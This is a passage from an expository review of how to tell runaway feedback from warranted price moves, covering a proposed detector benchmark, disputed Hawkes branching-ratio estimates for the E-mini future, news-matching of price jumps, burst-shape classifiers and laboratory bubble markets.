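No published benchmark, at least among research preprints, appears to test whether detectors can distinguish runaway feedback from warranted responses across the main possible causes. Such a benchmark would need at least five cases, shown here for a share whose price starts at its fundamental value of 100.

| Case | What the tester plants | Final price | Fundamental value | Correct answer |
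|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | Nothing | About 100 | 100 | No alarm |
| Warranted shock | True bad news | 90 | 90 | No alarm |
| Feedback without shock | A tiny sale and a loop gain of one or more | 90 | 100 | Runaway feedback |
| Amplified shock | Milder true news and reactions that enlarge the fall | 90 | 96 | A fall of 4 is warranted, and reactions added 6 |
| Shared false signal | A false headline that each agent reads separately | 90 | 100 | Unwarranted, but not feedback |

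The tester should record whether feedback occurred separately from how much of the change was warranted, because a single label cannot describe cases such as the false headline. The tester should also run the amplified shock with loop gains below one and above one. In some runs with a warranted shock, only one agent should know the news, like the informed seller in the earlier example. These runs would expose detectors that measure only the gain.

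Several existing simulations contain parts of this design:

- **Shocks to value.** Cao, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *DSLOB*, simulated an order book with market makers, trend followers, agents that estimate the fundamental value and agents that trade at random. They labelled data with no shock, a small shock or a large shock to the value that agents observe. The dataset tests price forecasts, and its labels do not show how much the trend followers added to each move.
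- **Feedback without an outside shock.** Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had language-model agents recommend songs, either with or without seeing how often earlier agents had recommended each one. The agents who could not see the counts provide a baseline without feedback.
- **A false signal.** *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) fixes an asset's value at $100 and exposes up to 800 agents to a fake headline. It uses 50 random seeds per setting, and runs with the same seed share the same noise and the same shock. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studies language-model traders with and without a shared information environment.
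- **Planted faults in agent software.** *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 logs from five multi-agent systems, with ten types of planted fault and matching runs without faults. The matching runs improved the diagnosis of one fault, context overflow, by up to 55 points, but did not help with faults that require a judgement about meaning or policy. A benchmark for feedback may have the same difficulty when the warranted response depends on what a message means.

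The size, duration and speed of the changes and the mix of agents should vary within every case. Each runaway fall should be paired with a justified fall of similar size and speed, or a detector could score well by measuring size alone. Some outside shocks should arrive at the same pace as the agents' reactions, because Koyama and Shinomoto's results predict that the two are most easily confused then.

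To avoid repeating the inverse crime, the tester should hold out whole mechanisms, because holding out only some random seeds would leave the same mechanism in both the tuning and test sets. For example, if a developer tunes a detector on trend followers that sell into a falling price, the tester could try it on market makers that withdraw their offers or on language-model agents that copy one another's messages.

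### Scoring the benchmark

The benchmark should report detection and false alarms for each case, because an overall accuracy figure would hide the errors that matter. The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common runaway feedback is. If it causes 1 in 100 sharp changes and Sornette's error rates apply to the rest, then out of 10,000 sharp changes, the detector with both explanations would raise about 71 correct alarms and 50 false ones. The detector with only the endogenous explanation would raise 78 correct alarms and 248 false ones, and the smoothing method that detected 94 percent of the episodes would raise 94 correct alarms and nearly 3,400 false ones.

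Showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 independent runs with no false alarms, so small tests cannot establish rates this low. Showing it separately for each held-out mechanism would require about 3,000 such runs per mechanism.

A safeguard has to act before an episode is over, but the detector in Sornette's simulations reads the complete record, including what happened afterward. In one set of 200 records, it located the end of the episode within one memory time in 87 percent of cases and the start in 54 percent. The start was harder to locate because few events occur early in an episode. When Sornette reran his analysis of the MERS outbreak using only the data available by each date, he could not establish runaway spread among the hospital patients until 1 June. By then, the branching ratio had been below one for several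 days. A benchmark should therefore give the detector one event at a time and record how much of the unwarranted change occurred before the alarm.

If a detector gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the tester can check its calibration. Of the runs it gives a 70 percent probability of runaway feedback, about 70 percent should contain it. For amplified shocks, the tester can also compare the detector's estimate of the warranted share of the change with the planted share, which is 4 out of 10 in the example. A detector can be well calibrated on familiar mechanisms and overconfident on new ones, so the tester should report calibration separately for the held-out mechanisms.

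Detectors should also be able to return "cannot tell". In some runs, outside events will follow the agents' reactions so closely that the timing fits either runaway feedback or justified change. A benchmark that required a yes or no on those runs would reward lucky guesses.

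## Estimates of self-excitation in market data

Nobody has planted a known cause in real market data, so an estimate of the branching ratio, n, can't be checked against one. Two research groups fitted Hawkes models to the same futures contract over nearly the same years. One found that n had more than doubled as trading became automated, while the other found that it had hardly changed and had always been close to one.

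### A rise from 0.3 to above 0.7

Filimonov and Sornette studied the E-mini S&P 500 future, a heavily traded contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index, from January 1998 to August 2010. They treated each change in the mid-price, the average of the best buying and selling offers, as an event, and counted 24.3 million events during regular trading hours.

They assumed that each event's influence fades exponentially and that the background rate is constant, and fitted the model separately in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. Trading is busy at the open and close and quiet at lunch, so a constant background rate is plausible only over short periods. But a shorter window contains fewer events and cuts off slow reactions.

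The average n was about 0.3 until mid-2000. It rose to 0.6 by autumn 2002 and to 0.7 by the end of 2006, then stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. Filimonov and Sornette concluded that earlier price changes had caused more than 70 percent of price changes since 2007, and noted that the rise coincided with the growth of algorithmic trading.

To check that n was not just another measure of activity, they kept the number of events in each day but randomized their times. Estimates of n from the randomized data were far below those from the real data, so the daily number of events does not explain the original estimates. But randomizing the times also erased any changes in the background rate within the day, so the drop cannot be attributed to the loss of triggering alone.

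The model appeared to fit well in short windows. A statistical test rejected it in 0.12 percent of the 10-minute windows and 12.6 percent of the 30-minute windows, but in more than half of the one-hour windows. The test was lenient. The data recorded times only to the nearest second, so Filimonov and Sornette placed events at random within each second, repeated this 50 times, and rejected the model in a window only if all 50 versions failed.

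### Why a longer memory changes the answer

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found that n fluctuated around one throughout. They used power-law instead of exponential fading. They also joined the regular trading hours of two months into one continuous record, after adjusting for the usual daily pattern of activity.

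Under a power law, the share of an event's direct effects that comes later than a time T is roughly

(τ₀ / T)^ε

where τ₀ is the shortest reaction time and ε determines how quickly the influence fades. Hardiman and colleagues estimated ε at about 0.15, which is very slow fading. If τ₀ is one second, about a third of an event's direct effects come more than half an hour later, beyond the reach of a 30-minute window. If τ₀ is a hundredth of a second, only about a sixth do. As trading speeds up, a fixed window therefore captures more of the same total, and the fitted n rises even if the true n is constant.

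Hardiman and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating a power-law process with n fixed at one and reaction times that shortened as they had in the market. They fitted the exponential model to the simulated data in 30-minute windows. The estimates started well below one and rose steadily over the simulated years, much as Filimonov and Sornette's had. Both groups agree that short-term self-excitation increased, but they disagree about total self-excitation.

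Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, offered a simpler estimate that requires no decay curve. It uses only the mean and variance of the number of events in windows of equal length:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean / variance)

Counts of independent events at a constant rate have a variance equal to their mean, which gives n = 0. With 30-second windows, the formula reproduced the rise that Filimonov and Sornette reported. Longer windows gave higher values, approaching one. When the window length was halved every 18 months to match the increasing speed of trading, the estimate stayed roughly constant from 1998 to 2013.

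The estimate approaches one because markets have busy and quiet spells on every time scale from seconds to months, so the variance keeps growing relative to the mean as the window lengthens. A Hawkes process with a constant background rate can match that pattern only if n equals one. But outside causes can also make the counts vary. Suppose events are independent, and news makes the average count 150 in half of the windows and 50 in the rest. The mean is 100 and the variance is 2,600, so the formula gives n = 0.80 even though no event triggered another.

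Hardiman and Bouchaud stress that their conclusion holds only if Hawkes processes represent markets exactly, and think the true dynamics may well be more complicated. In a stationary process with n equal to one, the background rate must be zero, so outside news would account for a vanishing share of price changes.

### Biases in the estimate

Filimonov and Sornette replied with *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, a 2013 preprint published in a journal in 2015. They simulated records with known branching ratios, added flaws like those in market data or in the fitting method, and fitted Hawkes models to the results.

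| Flaw | True n | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the gaps between events replaced by gaps twice as long as the longest | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Wrong shape of the power law at short delays | 0.8 | About 1 |
| Timestamps grouped by the second | 0 or 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Two records with different branching ratios joined together | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Two records whose background rates differ by 40 percent joined together | 0.5 | 0.9 |

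The market data contained outliers. The longest gap between events was more than ten times the 99th-percentile gap, compared with about three times in simulated Hawkes records. A power law has no typical time scale, so a power-law fit can attribute an event after a long silence to the event before it. Exponential decay is too fast to link events that far apart, and the outliers barely changed estimates based on it.

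**Short delays.** Hardiman and colleagues assumed that an event's influence starts at zero and peaks a moment later, because nobody reacts instantly. If the true influence is strongest immediately, this assumption raises the estimated n by about 0.2. Assuming that the influence is strongest immediately, when it actually peaks later, lowers the estimate by at most about 0.07.

**Grouped timestamps.** The exchange sent price updates in packages, and the data provider stamped them after they arrived. In October 2002 the packages were about a second apart on average. Hardiman and colleagues scattered events with identical timestamps within a millisecond, which can turn a package into a tight burst followed by silence. Filimonov and Sornette scattered them across the whole second, which avoids the false bursts but also hides any real reaction that took less than a second.

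**Regime shifts.** The number of E-mini price changes per day varied by a factor of two to five within two months. A model with a constant background rate can account for busy days only through triggering. Filimonov and Sornette simulated data with weak self-excitation (n = 0.3), exponential fading, and a background rate that followed the market's real daily activity. Fitting the power-law model to the simulated data often gave n above one, with ε between 0.1 and 0.3. Data with neither strong feedback nor a power law can therefore produce both of Hardiman and colleagues' main findings.

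Adjusting for the average daily pattern does not remove this problem, because the adjustment treats every departure from the pattern as feedback. On 18 September 2007, the US Federal Reserve announced an interest rate of 4.75 percent when investors had expected 5 percent. Price changes surged at once in response to this outside news, but the adjustment would count much of the surge as feedback. Filimonov and Sornette left days with scheduled economic announcements out of their analysis, which makes their background rate steadier but also excludes many of the rapid responses to news that a safeguard should ignore.

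**Competing solutions.** The fitting procedure searches for the parameters that make the data most probable, but it can stop at a good solution without finding the best one. For March and April 2001, n was 0.08 in the best solution and 1.11 in a worse one. Filimonov and Sornette argued that Hardiman and colleagues had reported the worse solution. Hardiman and Bouchaud answered that, although the best solution fits the data better statistically, it mainly describes the false bursts within each millisecond, and the other describes actual trading better.

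**Missing history.** Some events in a window are responses to events before it began, and the fit counts them as background, which biases the estimate of n downward. With ε at 0.15 and τ₀ at one second, Filimonov and Sornette calculate that 5 percent of an event's direct effects come more than about 490 trading days later. When they simulated slowly fading processes with n at 0.99 and fitted the exponential model in 30-minute windows, the estimates were much too low. Their own simulation supports Hardiman and colleagues' explanation of the low early values.

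Each group could reproduce the other's result from a process consistent with its own view. To choose between the two views, an analyst has to know how much the background rate changed.

### Estimates with a varying background

*Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* estimated the background rate and the triggering together for the Nikkei 225 mini, a Japanese index future, and found an average n of 0.41. The model overestimated n unless the background rate could change over a few tens of minutes.

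In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) chose how flexible the background should be using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. They strongly rejected n = 1 for the markets they studied.

Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, extended the method to the E-mini and to euro-dollar trading. Once the background could vary, n depended little on window length and was usually far from one. Keeping the background constant caused little bias in windows of up to two hours, but raised n by as much as 0.3 in windows spanning days. n was also higher at times of day when automated decisions seemed to dominate and fundamental news was scarce, as one would expect if n measures feedback.

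However, the statistical criteria may not be enough to choose between models. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) fitted Hawkes models to price changes in a feed that combines quotes from several exchanges. A higher background rate could compensate for a lower n, even when the background was allowed to vary by half hour and by day, and the criteria could not distinguish between some of these versions. Analysts still report single estimates of n. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates n at 0.75 for bitcoin, assuming that excitation decays exponentially, and concludes that the market itself determines about 75 percent of mid-price changes.

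The dispute does not overturn the finding that short-term self-excitation increased between 1998 and 2010, although faster reactions could explain this without any increase in total self-excitation. The claim that markets are always at n = 1 looks weak, because it depends on attributing slow changes in activity to triggering. Sornette co-wrote both papers that reject the claim, but the Nikkei estimate is also evidence against it. Studies have not found a single value of n for a market that holds regardless of the analyst's choice of events, window, decay curve and background.

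### Order splitting

Even a perfect estimate of how events cluster would not remove one confounder, which is that investors often send big orders in pieces. The later trades then look like reactions to the earlier ones, as with the fund that sold its holding in fifty pieces.

Counting mid-price changes instead of trades helps somewhat. Filimonov and Sornette point out that splitting every trade in two leaves the path of the mid-price unchanged. But a large order can use up the best offers, wait for new ones and use those up too, moving the mid-price each time.

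The mean and variance formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose investors make independent decisions at random times, and each decision produces 25 price changes within one counting window. The variance is then 25 times the mean, so the formula gives n = 0.8, similar to the E-mini estimates since 2007. With five price changes per decision, it gives 0.55. The formula gives these values even though no investor reacts to any other and every order could be a correct response to news.

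An operator who records which agent sent each order, and under which instruction, can remove this confounder by merging the orders from each instruction into one event before fitting the model. This cannot be done with anonymous timestamps alone. The merged data would still include cases where one agent's decision provoked another's.

### What a high branching ratio supports

An n of 0.8 suggests that, under the chosen model, most events followed earlier events too closely for the background rate to explain. It does not show that 80 percent of a particular price fall came from feedback, or that the fall was unwarranted, because the fitted model ignores the size of price changes and the fundamental value. *Exogenous and endogenous factors affecting stock market transactions*, a study of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, notes that investors may follow earlier trades rationally as well as blindly.

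Filimonov and Sornette compared two sharp falls in American share prices. The first, on 27 April 2010, came after a rating agency downgraded the debt of Greece and Portugal. The second was the Flash Crash of 6 May, when the E-mini fell by a similar amount on similar trading volume. In April n stayed within its normal range, and they classify that fall as purely exogenous. But the normal range was already around 0.7, so in the model most price changes that day were still responses to earlier ones. An alarm set at a fixed threshold of 0.7 would therefore have gone off on ordinary days too.

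On 6 May, n rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. By 14:30, about 15 minutes before the peak, it had passed a threshold that only 5 percent of normal readings exceed, while the trading rate was still rising much as it had in April. A change in n may therefore be more informative than its level. But with a new reading every five minutes, an ordinary day would produce about four readings above that threshold.

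Hardiman and Bouchaud found a similar pattern for 6 May using the mean and variance of event counts in 10-second windows. Their result confirms that activity became unusually uneven, but sharp changes in the background rate within each ten-minute period would also have raised their estimate.

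## Matching price jumps to news and reading the shape of a burst

A branching ratio is based only on the timing of market events. An analyst can also look for outside causes directly, usually by detecting price jumps (price changes far larger than normal for the time) and searching a news archive for items released at about the same moment. The analyst calls jumps with no matching news endogenous.

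### Large daily moves and the next day's newspaper

Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, listed the 50 largest one-day moves in the S&P index since 1946 and looked up how the New York Times had explained each one. Some explanations are convincing. The index fell 6.62 percent on the Monday after President Eisenhower's heart attack in September 1955. But it had fallen slightly more, by 6.73 percent, on 3 September 1946, when the newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices". For most of the 50 days, Cutler and colleagues did not consider the news cited by the Times particularly important.

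They also started from the news and looked at the prices. After 49 major events between 1941 and 1987, such as wars and elections, the index moved by an average of 1.46 percent, compared with 0.56 percent on all days. The difference is modest, given that they chose only events that the newspaper said had affected the market. Cornell (2013) later returned to the question in *What Moves Stock Prices* and, according to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, found that large moves had become, if anything, harder to tie to economic news.

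Journalists write their explanations after seeing the price, so they may find a story for a move that had no outside cause. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps*, by Baker, Bloom and colleagues, examines newspaper accounts of 6,200 large daily jumps in 16 countries and records both the reported cause and how clear it seemed. Daily data also cannot show whether the news or the price change came first.

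### Matching minute by minute

In *Stock price jumps* (2008), Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues compared one-minute price changes with news from Dow Jones. They counted a change as a jump if it was more than four times the average size over two hours. A typical stock had seven or eight jumps a day but only one news item every three days, so news about the company could explain less than 5 percent of the jumps even if every item caused one. When the threshold was eight times the average, there was one jump every day and a half, so news could explain up to half of them.

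The share of jumps with news depends on how large a price change must be to count as a jump. In these data, the total number of jumps falls with the fourth power of the threshold, while the number with news falls only with the power of 2.7. Doubling the threshold therefore multiplies the share by about 2.5. Even so, Bouchaud calculates that jumps with news would outnumber those without only at a threshold of around 60 times the normal price change, far beyond the range observed.

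Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen used a more careful definition in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*. They studied 300 American stocks from January 2015 to January 2020 and gave each one-minute return a jump score:

J = r / (σf)

Here r is the return based on the mid-price, σ is the stock's volatility over the previous 390 minutes (one trading day), and f adjusts for the usual level of activity at that time of day. A return counted as a jump if J was above about 4.36 or below about −4.36. If returns followed a normal distribution without jumps, there would be about a 1 percent chance of at least one return crossing that threshold in a day. In the data, stocks averaged 0.7 jumps a day each, for a total of 258,671.

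Jumps often follow one another closely, so Marcaccioli and colleagues grouped those that were closer together than chance would explain. This left 197,197 clusters, most of them containing a single jump. They grouped news items in the same way and counted a cluster of jumps as news-related if it began between one minute before and four minutes after the start of a news cluster. They then excluded several kinds of jump:

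- jumps in the first or last 15 minutes of trading;
- clusters that overlapped with jumps in more than 30 other stocks, because market-wide or industry news might have caused them;
- clusters without a match that began while a news cluster was still in progress;
- clusters within 100 minutes of another in the same stock.

About 1 percent of the remaining 106,680 clusters (1,073) matched news. That figure is for jumps in single stocks during trading hours, and companies release most of their important news when the market is closed.

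### Whether "no news found" means endogenous

News feeds are incomplete. Joulin and colleagues also had a Reuters feed, but only 8,000 of its 32,000 items had a Dow Jones counterpart within 15 minutes. Their matching rule may have missed some, because it required half an hour without news before each item. Company feeds also omit political news. At 14:13 on 24 September 2019, 248 stocks jumped. *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) traces this to Nancy Pelosi's announcement of an impeachment inquiry into President Trump, which a search for company news would not find.

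News items missing from the 2021 study's feed are unlikely to explain most of its unmatched jumps. Even if the feed contained only one in ten of the relevant items, only about 11,000 of the 106,680 clusters would have had a public cause. A missing item could still explain any particular jump, which matters because a safeguard has to assess jumps individually.

News timestamps can be late. When Dow Jones and Reuters both carried a story, Dow Jones was first in two-thirds of cases and ahead by a minute and a half on average. A rule that allows a jump to begin at most one minute before the news would have failed to match the tariff rally of April 2025 to its news, because the rally began two minutes before the first post on X.

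Some matches between price jumps and news are accidental. Across their full sample, Joulin and colleagues counted one news item per stock every five trading days. At that rate, a five-minute matching window would produce nearly 300 matches among 106,680 clusters by chance. The 2021 study used a different news feed, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a sizeable part of the study's news group may be accidental matches.

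A price jump without news can still be a response to outside facts if investors trade on private information. Joulin and colleagues argue that informed investors would not cause jumps, because they would trade slowly to avoid revealing what they know. They also found that very large trading volumes did not cause the largest price changes. But an investor who expects a story to become public within a minute has a strong reason to trade quickly, as do rivals with the same information, and their trades would cause a jump.

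A single agent's error, such as a mistyped order or a faulty algorithm, can move the price without news or any reaction from other agents. Some price jumps that match no news therefore involve no feedback.

Matching a price jump to news does not show that the whole jump was warranted. Matching would attribute the entire fall of 10 in the earlier mixed case to the ruling, and would link the tariff rally to a false headline.

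### Studies that find a closer link

Several studies connect more price movements to news. In *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues found considerably more evidence of a link when they used text analysis to identify relevant news and its tone. In *Jumps in Financial Markets*, Lee and Mykland introduced the jump test that the 2021 study built on, and they associate single-stock jumps with earnings announcements and other company news. *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) describes jumps as almost always associated with news.

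The clearest evidence comes from after-hours trading. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) examined 50 heavily traded American stocks from 2008 to 2020, using a jump test designed for the noisy prices outside regular hours. Prices jumped in more than 90 percent of after-hours sessions with an earnings announcement, 3.67 percent of after-hours sessions without one, and 2.95 percent of regular sessions.

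Even if nearly every important announcement causes a jump, most jumps can still have no announcement behind them. Suppose a company reports earnings after hours four times in a year of 252 trading days. At the rates above, it would have between three and four sessions with jumps after earnings and about 16 or 17 other sessions with jumps, so more than 80 percent of its sessions with jumps would not follow an earnings release. Other news could explain some of these, but *So Many Jumps, So Few News* found a similar pattern after including company, industry and economic news. Most relevant items led quickly to jumps, while the vast majority of jumps had no identifiable public news.

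Studies define a jump very differently. Christensen and colleagues found jumps in about one regular session in 34, the 2021 study found 0.7 jumps per stock per day, and Joulin and colleagues found seven or eight. The studies also cover different stocks and years, but a share of "jumps without news" means little unless the analyst states the jump test.

Christensen and colleagues also checked whether prices moved far enough. They simulated buying after good earnings surprises and selling after bad ones. In 2008–2015, this strategy earned a significant 0.8 percent per trade even with a ten-second delay, so the first movement had been too small on average. In 2016–2020, it earned no significant profit after the spread, so the later, extremely fast jumps in these stocks seem to have been about the right size on average. An average cannot show that any one jump was right, but an alarm based on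 speed would have flagged many of them.

### The build-up before a jump and the decay after it

If the news feed is incomplete, the movement of the price around a jump may provide another clue. Marcaccioli and colleagues averaged the absolute jump score across clusters. When a cluster matched news, volatility barely rose beforehand, increased abruptly and then decayed. Without news, volatility began to rise up to 75 minutes before the jump and decayed more slowly afterward. They fitted each pattern with two power laws:

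before the shock: |J(t)| = a / (t_c − t)^p + d

after the shock: |J(t)| = b / (t − t_c)^q + d

- t_c is the time of the shock.
- d is the baseline volatility.
- a and b set the size of the build-up and the aftermath.
- p and q determine how steeply volatility rises and falls.

For clusters without news, the pre-shock exponent p was 0.36 and the decay exponent q was 0.40. For clusters with news, p was 0.08, so volatility was almost flat before the shock, and q was 0.68. An hour after the shock, excess volatility is 19 percent of its one-minute level if q is 0.40, and 6 percent if q is 0.68.

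Marcaccioli and colleagues summarise earlier work that found the same difference in book sales on Amazon and in views of about five million YouTube videos. When interest spreads from person to person, views climb gradually to a peak and then fall almost symmetrically. When something outside the network causes the peak, there is almost no build-up and the decline is faster.

A self-exciting model with a branching ratio close to one predicts these shapes. An outside shock hits a quiet system, so only the reactions to that shock follow it. An internal burst usually peaks after many earlier events, whose delayed effects continue to arrive. If the influence of an event fades as 1 / t^(1+θ), volatility should decay with exponent 1 − θ after an outside shock, and should rise and fall with exponent 1 − 2θ around an internal burst. With θ = 0.3, these exponents are 0.7 and 0.4, close to the market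 results. The value of θ found for books and videos is also 0.3.

This agreement does not establish that markets have a branching ratio near one. The 2021 paper notes that this claim is disputed and treats the equations as a convenient description. An unexplained jump may also keep traders anxious for longer, which Bouchaud suggests as another reason for the slower decay. The model also predicts equal activity before and after an internal burst, but b was about 2.5 times a for clusters without news. Marcaccioli and colleagues note that news missing from their database could have caused part of that imbalance.

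### How well the shape identifies individual jumps

Averages over thousands of clusters hide the noise in each one. To classify individual clusters, Marcaccioli and colleagues used only those with at least two jumps and then discarded poor fits.

| Clusters | Total | Matched to news | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained | 106,680 | 1,073 | 1.0% |
| At least two jumps | 10,491 | 391 | 3.7% |
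| Acceptable fit | 5,782 | 321 | 5.6% |

The fit was acceptable for 82 percent of the news clusters with at least two jumps but for only 54 percent of the others. The test therefore covers a small part of the data and disproportionately excludes clusters without news.

The classifier used p, q and the asymmetry between activity before and after the jump. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.73, meaning it had a 73% chance of rating a randomly chosen news cluster as more news-like than a randomly chosen cluster without news. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. On data withheld from the fitting, the AUC averaged 0.72. An alternative fitting method in the paper's appendix reached 0.82.

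These AUCs are well above chance but low for an automatic safeguard. Suppose the scores for news jumps and other jumps follow normal distributions with equal spread. With an AUC of 0.73, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of news jumps would catch only about 22 percent of the other jumps. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the other jumps would wrongly flag about two-thirds of news jumps. With an AUC of 0.82, those figures would be about 36 percent and one-half.

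The news feed also supplied the labels used to score the classifier. If a fifth of the clusters labelled "no news" were responses to news missing from the feed, and had the same shapes as the news clusters, a true AUC of 0.79 would be measured as 0.73. Better labels might therefore improve the score, but nobody can tell from these data by how much.

### Shapes found without news labels

Aubrun and colleagues classified 37,452 price jumps from 2015 to 2022 without using news to define the groups. They used wavelets, which are short wave patterns that can be stretched to different lengths and compared with a record to measure slow and fast changes. They computed 42 of these measurements for each jump, over two hours of returns, then looked for the combinations that varied most between jumps.

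The most important combination again compared volatility before and after the jump. About half the jumps had more activity after than before, the shape associated with outside causes, but only 4.3 percent occurred within three minutes of a recorded news item. Aubrun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to jumps shared across an industry, which the 2021 study had excluded. They suggest that one stock may jump because of its own trading, and traders in other stocks then react as if that jump were news. The other stocks would jump with no build-up, even though the cause came from within the market.

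They found 2,534 occasions on which several stocks jumped in the same minute. The number of stocks involved followed a power law, as expected under contagion, and a mixture of branching ratios up to about 0.9 could produce that distribution. However, one-minute data cannot show which stock moved first, and any one of these occasions could have had an unrecorded common cause.

The shape of a burst thus depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, as well as on whether agents expected the shock.

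| Event | Expected shape | Cause suggested by the shape | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise news | Abrupt rise, then decay | Outside | Outside |
| Scheduled or leaked news | Build-up before the jump | Inside | Outside |
| Self-exciting trading in one stock | Build-up and slow decay | Inside | Inside |
| Contagion from another stock | Abrupt rise | Outside | Inside the market |
| One agent's mistaken order | Abrupt rise | Outside | Inside, without feedback at first |

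Aubrun and colleagues also found a group of jumps with a build-up but little activity afterward. These could come from internal bursts that traders quickly dismissed or from scheduled announcements that turned out to be unimportant.

The direction of later price changes adds some information. On average, prices partly reversed after most kinds of jump, but not after those with the most strongly exogenous shape. A reversal suggests that the first move was too large, but that move could still have been an exaggerated response to real news.

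### What a safeguard could know at the time of the jump

Measuring the decay rate, the asymmetry and any reversal requires data from after the jump. Aubrun and colleagues used an hour of later data, and the alternative fit in the 2021 study used 80 minutes. The full shape test therefore cannot be used to decide whether to stop a fall that lasts a few minutes. It could help investigators review the fall afterward or select past cases for testing a faster detector.

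Only the build-up appears early enough to act on, and neither study reports how well it classifies jumps alone. Both studies also started from jumps and looked backward, so they do not show how often volatility builds up for an hour without a jump. An alarm based on the build-up would go off in those cases too, and before many scheduled announcements. An operator can suppress alarms around events on a published calendar, but not around leaks.

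News matching can be faster when there is a relevant headline, which a program can detect within seconds. The program can then treat the price change as less suspicious, provided it also checks whether the headline is true. Finding no headline is weaker evidence, because the feed may carry the story a minute later or never.

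## Laboratory markets and estimates of fundamental value

An analyst who matches a price jump to a headline attributes the whole jump to the news. If the analyst also knows the fundamental value, they can separate warranted movement towards that value from unwarranted movement past it or away from it.

| Event | Price before | Price after | Value | Warranted part | Unwarranted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
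| Correct response to bad news | 100 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Overshoot | 100 | 85 | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Milder news, enlarged by reactions | 100 | 90 | 96 | 4 | 6 |
| Movement in the wrong direction | 100 | 90 | 105 | 0 | 10 |
| Collapse of an inflated price | 130 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 0 |

The collapse in the last row is justified even if agents sold only because others were selling. Comparing the price with the fundamental value therefore shows whether a change was justified, but not whether feedback caused it.

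### Markets where the experimenter sets the value

In a laboratory market, an experimenter can fix an asset's value by deciding what dividends it will pay. Smith, Suchanek and Williams pioneered this kind of market in 1988, typically with 15 trading periods and nine to twelve participants. Everyone knew the odds of each dividend and the number of periods left, so anyone could work out the asset's value. Prices still often rose far above that value and then crashed.

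Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2003), in *Bubbles and Experience*, used a smaller version. Six students traded shares for ten periods of two minutes each. Three started with $2 and six shares, and three with $6 and two shares. After each period, every share paid either nothing or 20 cents, with equal probability. The average payment is 10 cents, so with k periods left a share is worth

value = 10 cents × k

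The fundamental value falls from 100 cents in the first period to 10 in the last. A price that stays at 100 is therefore 50 cents too high by the sixth period, but a detector that looks for sudden changes would not flag it. A lucky dividend does not change the value of the remaining payments, so a price rise in response to one is unwarranted.

The formula assumes that traders are indifferent to risk. Someone who enjoys gambling might pay more than 10k cents, but a share can never pay more than 20k cents. In one session, prices at times exceeded twice the value. Dividends could not have repaid those buyers, who could profit only by reselling. Dufwenberg (2013), in *Banking on Experiments?*, points out that buying to resell can be rational for a trader who expects the bubble to keep growing and hopes to sell just before it bursts.

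Traders' experience changed the results. Each group played the ten-period market three times, and the experimenters then replaced two or four of the six traders with newcomers for a fourth round. The table shows the median of five sessions for how closely prices followed fundamental value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Newcomers in round 4 | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of six | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
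| Four of six | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In eight of the ten sessions, prices followed the fundamental value more closely in the fourth round than in the first. With five sessions per mix, the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.063 for each). The result surprised specialists, since most of the thirty or so who made predictions at a conference had expected bubbles with either mix. The trading rules and the value path were the same in every round, so the improvement came from the traders.

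### Whether traders understood the value

Few real shares lose value on a fixed schedule, and some participants may not have realised that the shares in the experiment did. If each misjudged the value separately, the bubble was partly a shared error, as when several programs read the same false headline. In one of the sessions that did not improve, prices rose over the ten periods while the shares' fundamental value fell, and Dufwenberg and colleagues suspect that some traders did not understand the market.

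Later experiments support this objection. Huber and Kirchler (2012), among others, reduced mispricing by making the declining value easier to understand. In another experiment, bubbles disappeared when participants were cognitively sophisticated enough.

A few traders with understanding may not be enough to prevent a bubble, however. King and colleagues had some participants read the 1988 paper before trading, and bubbles still formed except in a market that allowed short selling, which lets a trader profit from a fall in price by selling borrowed shares. Prices can also stay near fundamental value for reasons other than traders' understanding. Baghestanian and Walker report in *Thar She Blows Again* that bubbles return when the experimenter reduces anchoring, the tendency to hold on to an initial number.

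Confusion probably explains a good part of the bubbles among novices, so their markets are weaker evidence that feedback caused the mispricing. They are still useful for testing whether a detector recognises an unwarranted price, because experimenters know the asset's fundamental value exactly, whatever the traders believed.

### The same value with opposite feedback

In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) changed the feedback itself. Participants predicted the next price instead of trading, and a formula set that price from their average forecast. An earlier account, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), describes 78 participants in 13 markets of six, whose pay depended on their accuracy.

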